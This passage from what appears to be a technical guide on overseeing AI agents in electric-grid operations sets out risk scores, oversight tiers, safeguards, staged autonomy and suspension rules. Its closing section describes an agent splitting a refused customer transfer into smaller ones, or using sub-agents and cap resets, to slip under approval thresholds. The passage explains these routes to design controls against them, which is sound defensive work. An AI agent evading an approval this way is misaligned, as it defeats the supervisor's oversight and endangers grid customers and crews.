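Adding the factors' scores lets mild factors outweigh a lethal one. The step from an outage to a death counts for one point, the same as the step from giving advice to acting within limits. But the scores only label categories, and the gaps between them aren't equal. If a score of 1 stands for $2,000 of harm and a score of 3 for a death valued at $10 million, the second harm is 5,000 times as large, but it adds only two more points to the total.

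The Idaho workbook has this problem, because an AI use can get the maximum score of 5 for safety, collect ten more points in other categories and still count as low risk. An error in C that killed a crew member might score 5 for safety, 5 for reputation and 2 for cost. With a total of 12, the utility would not have to do the deeper analysis. However, the workbook's separate catalogue of AI uses rates software that works out switching sequences during outages as high consequence. The form has a space for the catalogue rating, so a careful team would notice the conflict. A simple fix would be to treat any use that scores 4 or 5 for safety as high risk, whatever its total.

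Multiplying the scores is worse, because a zero on any factor makes the whole product zero. Three scores from 0 to 3 have 64 possible combinations, and 37 of them contain a zero, including 7 of the 16 with the highest consequence score. Starting the scale at 1 removes the zeros but does not solve the problem, since relay settings would then score 8 and feeder switching 18.

The expected-loss formula can multiply its factors because they are probabilities and costs, so a zero in any of them means no expected loss. Ratings cannot be multiplied this way, because a score of 0 means only that the action is in the lowest category. Srivastava also rules out multiplying such ratings.

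Taking the worst score protects against both errors but causes many unnecessary reviews. Of the 64 combinations, 37 have a worst score of 3, and in 14 of those the consequence score is only 0 or 1. For example, a text message telling customers about planned work would score 3 for irreversibility because nobody can unsend it, even though a mistake would only annoy people. Singapore's framework for AI agents similarly lists several separate triggers for human approval, including high stakes, irreversibility and unusual behaviour.

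The rule also can't separate B from C. With their usual limits in place, B scores (2, 1, 1) and C scores (2, 2, 2), so both have a worst score of 2. The utility would have to review both or neither. If it reviewed both, only about one in 200 reviewed requests would be for feeder switching.

### Starting with consequence

A better rule bases the starting point on consequence and adjusts it using the other two scores. The rest of this scheme is an invented illustration. The irreversibility scores apply classes R0 to R3 to an action's effects.

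| Score | Authority | Consequence | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads data; nobody relies on the output | Inconvenience | No outside effect |
| 1 | Advises or drafts | Minor damage or a brief local outage | Software can reverse the effects |
| 2 | Acts within limits enforced outside the agent | Damaged equipment, or thousands of people without power | Reversal takes people, time or money |
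| 3 | Acts without such limits | Death, serious injury or a citywide blackout | Permanent |

The utility then goes down this list and stops at the first line that fits:

1. **Draft only**, if consequence is 3. The agent prepares the work, and qualified people check it and carry it out.
2. **Approve**, if consequence is 2 and either authority or irreversibility is at least 2. The agent acts after a named person approves.
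3. **Limit**, if consequence is 2 in any other case, or if it is 1 and either authority is at least 2 or irreversibility is 3. The agent works within an operating envelope.
4. **Record**, in all other cases. The agent works freely within its permissions, software logs what it does and staff audit a sample.

This rule puts the mis-scored relay settings (1, 3, 0) in the strictest tier. It requires a person's approval or action for 28 of the 64 combinations. If the worst score alone set the tier, with 3 meaning "draft only" and 2 meaning "approve", the number would be 56. The utility can list all 64 combinations in a spreadsheet and confirm that raising a score never leads to less checking. This test would reveal the kind of flaw found in R-BED's list.

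The rule is for actions where a person has time to decide, so it doesn't cover load shedding and other automatic responses.

### Scores before and after safeguards

Each action needs two sets of scores, one before safeguards and one after. The first shows how bad things could get, and therefore how thoroughly the utility should test the safeguards. The second determines the daily oversight tier. A safeguard should lower a score only if it works outside the AI system, prevents or caps the harm, and has passed a test. If a safeguard stops working, the scores from before safeguards apply at once.

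Srivastava's rule is stricter because it rates severity before counting safeguards. If that rating alone set the tier, C would be "draft only" even when a physical lock makes it impossible to energise a line with a crew on it. Keeping both sets of scores lets the utility account for the lock and still record what would happen if it failed.

### The full scheme for the four actions

| | A: alarm summary | B: voltage setpoint | C: feeder switching | D: relay settings |
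|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before safeguards | (1, 3, 3) | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 3, 3) | (3, 3, 3) |
| Main safeguards | Software always displays alarms that could mean danger to life | Voltage band, step limit and daily cap | Physical lock; credential for two named switches | No connection between the agent and any relay |
| Scores after safeguards | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (1, 3, 3) |
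| Oversight tier | Record | Limit | Approve | Draft only |
| Authentication | Agent's own key; signed summary | Key in a security chip; every command signed | The same, with attestation before each job; FIDO2 login for the approver | FIDO2 login for both engineers, who sign the final file |
| Out-of-band verification | Original alarms on a separate display | Customers' meters | Separate phone, second load reading and call to the crew leader | Independent calculation, then a check on the relay itself |
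| Approver | Nobody | Nobody for each change; two engineers for the envelope | Control-room operator, plus the shift supervisor before energising a repaired line | Two protection engineers |
| Escalation deadline | None; the operator uses the original alarms | 30 minutes for a request outside the band, from the shift supervisor | 10 minutes, then the shift supervisor | Two working days, then the head of protection engineering |
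| Default if nobody answers | All original alarms stay visible | The request lapses; if the agent fails, targets return to 120 volts in half-volt steps | Customers stay on their present feeder; a job already under way goes to the safe state for that step | The present setting stays, with a faster route if it is already dangerous |

If the summary were the operator's only source, A would belong in the strictest tier, because a missing alarm could be fatal. But having a person approve every summary during a storm would defeat the purpose of the summaries. Software that always displays the most dangerous alarms solves the problem without adding reviews.

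The D column is strict for an agent that writes a file because the two engineers are the column's only safeguard against a wrong number reaching a relay. The consequence score therefore stays at 3.

People will disagree about some scores, and the difference between a 2 and a 3 for consequence can change who operates the switch. Two teams could score each action separately and use the higher score until they agree. Srivastava says that whether trained reviewers would agree on such ratings still needs to be tested.

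The utility should also check that its staff have time for the work the table creates. R-BED handles a shortage of monitoring staff by covering the strictest tier first and giving managers a list of what nobody is checking. Quietly moving actions to a lower tier instead would hide the shortage.

### What should raise a tier

The scores apply to an action under the conditions in which the utility tested it, so the checking should change when those conditions change. The thresholds below are invented.

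| Change | Sign of it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Novel conditions | Load, temperature or network layout outside the tested range | B gets a narrower band; C moves to "draft only" |
| Attack under way | Failed signatures, conflicting readings or an official warning | The agent loses control of equipment; staff confirm requests on an unaffected channel |
| Many devices at once | One update or plan would affect more than 20 devices within an hour | The utility scores all the changes as one action |
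| Stale evidence | A test result has passed its expiry date | The action moves up one tier until it passes a new test |
| Recent model update | The model's version differs from the tested one | The action moves up one tier until the affected tests pass |

An action can move up a tier without needing more approvals. A storm is a novel condition, but control-room operators have the least time during one. If B moved to "approve", they could face up to 100 extra requests a day, which is B's daily cap. Returning every target to 120 volts would protect customers without taking any of the operators' time. With C, someone has to restore supply, so the utility needs more people on shift.

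Srivastava proposes recording which parts of a system each test result depends on, and how strongly, so that a model update doesn't invalidate every result. If a result depends critically on the model, a small patch requires checking whether the result still holds, a minor update requires repeating the test, and a major update cancels the result. If the model is only peripheral to the result, even a major update requires no more than a check.

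For C, the utility would repeat the test of the agent's switching plans after a major update, because that test depends critically on the model. It would keep the result of the physical lock test, which doesn't depend on the model. This saves work only if engineers record every dependency. The method also doesn't account for many small patches adding up to a large change, as Srivastava acknowledges. The utility could set its own limit, such as a full retest after five patches or three months, whichever comes first.

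### What may lower a tier

Three kinds of evidence can justify less checking. The first is a tested envelope, which means engineers have tried every value the limits should allow or reject. The second is proven rollback, which means staff or software have reversed the action under realistic conditions. If 59 practice reversals in a row succeed, the utility can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of reversals would fail. The third is measured performance, which comes from records of real work and from tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors.

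Each kind of evidence has a limit. A tested envelope for B doesn't help if customers' meters give false readings, and rolling back C may fail if a storm has cut off communications.

Software can raise a tier by itself, but only a person should lower one, after seeing evidence that meets a standard set before the test. Srivastava adds that for serious harms, the person who authorizes the system should not be someone who evaluated it or whose department benefits from it. Otherwise, a manager under pressure to show savings could decide that an approval gate was no longer necessary.

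### How an agent earns autonomy

EPRI describes autonomy as a "governed capability", meaning that a utility grants it by degrees and adds safeguards as the system's reach grows. For C, the utility could use four stages:

1. The agent plans each job, but nobody uses the plan. Engineers compare it with the one the control-room operators wrote.
2. Operators check the agent's plan and do the switching themselves.
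3. The agent operates each switch after an operator approves that step.
4. An operator approves the whole job once, and software stops it if conditions change.

The utility might require 59 jobs without a dangerous error before each move to the next stage. At 50 jobs a year, the three moves would take about three and a half years. Simulator exercises could shorten this time, but they can't fully replace real jobs, because a simulator contains only the problems that someone thought to include.

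Under the invented cost figures used earlier, B and C differ greatly in whether a good enough record could eventually justify removing the approval gate altogether. For B, 20 thorough random audits without a failure would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that reviewing every adjustment isn't worth the cost.

Reviewing C is worthwhile even if only one job in 70,000 fails. Ruling out a failure rate that high would take about 210,000 consecutive jobs without a failure, or 4,200 years at the present pace. The agent's record can therefore justify simpler approval of C, such as one approval per job, but it can't realistically justify removing approval.

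C could leave the "approve" tier only if an error did less harm, however good the agent's record. Suppose new equipment reconnected customers within seconds of a failed transfer and prevented overloads. The worst outcome might then be a brief outage, which would lower the consequence score to 1 and move C to "limit".

### How an agent loses autonomy

Permission should expire on a fixed date unless renewed, so that someone reviews the evidence again even if nothing has gone wrong. Srivastava's illustrative maximum is 180 days for the second-strictest monitoring tier and a year for the two tiers below it.

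Some events should end permission sooner. Under R-BED's default rules, the organisation stops the system after a serious harm and keeps it stopped until it has reviewed the case. If a safeguard fails a retest, the organisation passes the decision to someone more senior, and stops the system if nothing else prevents the harm. After repeated near misses, the organisation must fix the cause and test again.

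Letting the agent do fewer jobs is a poor substitute for stopping it. If an error in C could kill someone because the lock has failed, limiting the agent to 5% of jobs makes a death less likely overall but leaves each of those jobs just as dangerous. Srivastava therefore allows a system with such a gap to keep running only if a tested safeguard blocks that particular route to harm.

For frequent actions, a single error should not trigger a suspension. If B fails one time in 200, the utility should expect about four failures a month, so a rule that suspended the agent after one failure would do so almost every month. If the threshold were more than ten failures in a month, chance alone would trigger a suspension only about once in 20 years, assuming the failures are independent. For C, one dangerous error is enough reason to stop and investigate.

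People who like working with the agent may hesitate to report near misses if each report could lead the operator to withdraw it. Software should therefore count what it can measure without relying on their reports, such as refused commands, reversed jobs and differences between planned and final switch positions.

### Catching an action split into small ones

A rule that applies to each action separately can fail if a large action is split into small ones. Suppose the shift supervisor has to approve any transfer of more than 1,000 customers, and the agent needs to move 2,700. It could make three transfers of 900 without approval. An attacker might split the transfer to avoid review, but the agent might also do so without an attacker, because smaller transfers would still let it reach its goal after the supervisor refuses the large one.

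*A-CPES* (2026), a reference framework for AI agents in energy systems, concludes that static boundaries can't contain an agent's way of working. Engineers set the boundaries of grid software in advance, but an agent chooses its tools, steps and sub-agents while it works. The conclusion seems too pessimistic about limits on an agent's total effect, which hold whatever the agent chooses.

In this example, software would add up the customers moved in the past 24 hours. The first transfer of 900 would go ahead with the usual approval. The second would bring the total to 1,800, so the software would hold it and show the supervisor both transfers together.

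The way the software counts matters:

- **By equipment, not by agent.** If ten sub-agents each had their own cap of 100 voltage changes a day, they could make 1,000 between them.
- **Over a moving period.** If the cap resets at midnight, an agent could make 100 changes just before midnight and 100 just after.
- **Across the whole task.** Srivastava recommends judging the full sequence of actions against the agent's limits, with the rule that a sub-agent never has authority its parent lacks.

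These totals will sometimes stop legitimate work. After a storm, operators may need to move 10,000 customers in an evening, and asking the supervisor about every transfer would slow the restoration. The supervisor could instead approve a restoration plan with its own total, list of feeders and end time. The software would count each transfer against that total until the plan expired.

A large change can get past any daily total if it is split into small steps over a long enough period. Suppose someone raises a relay's 600-amp threshold by 10 amps a month. The two engineers who check each change see a difference of less than 2%, which might look like routine tuning, but after a year the threshold is 720 amps. The approval screen should compare the proposed setting with the last full engineering study as well as with the previous value, so that the engineers would see a 20% increase that no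 study supports.
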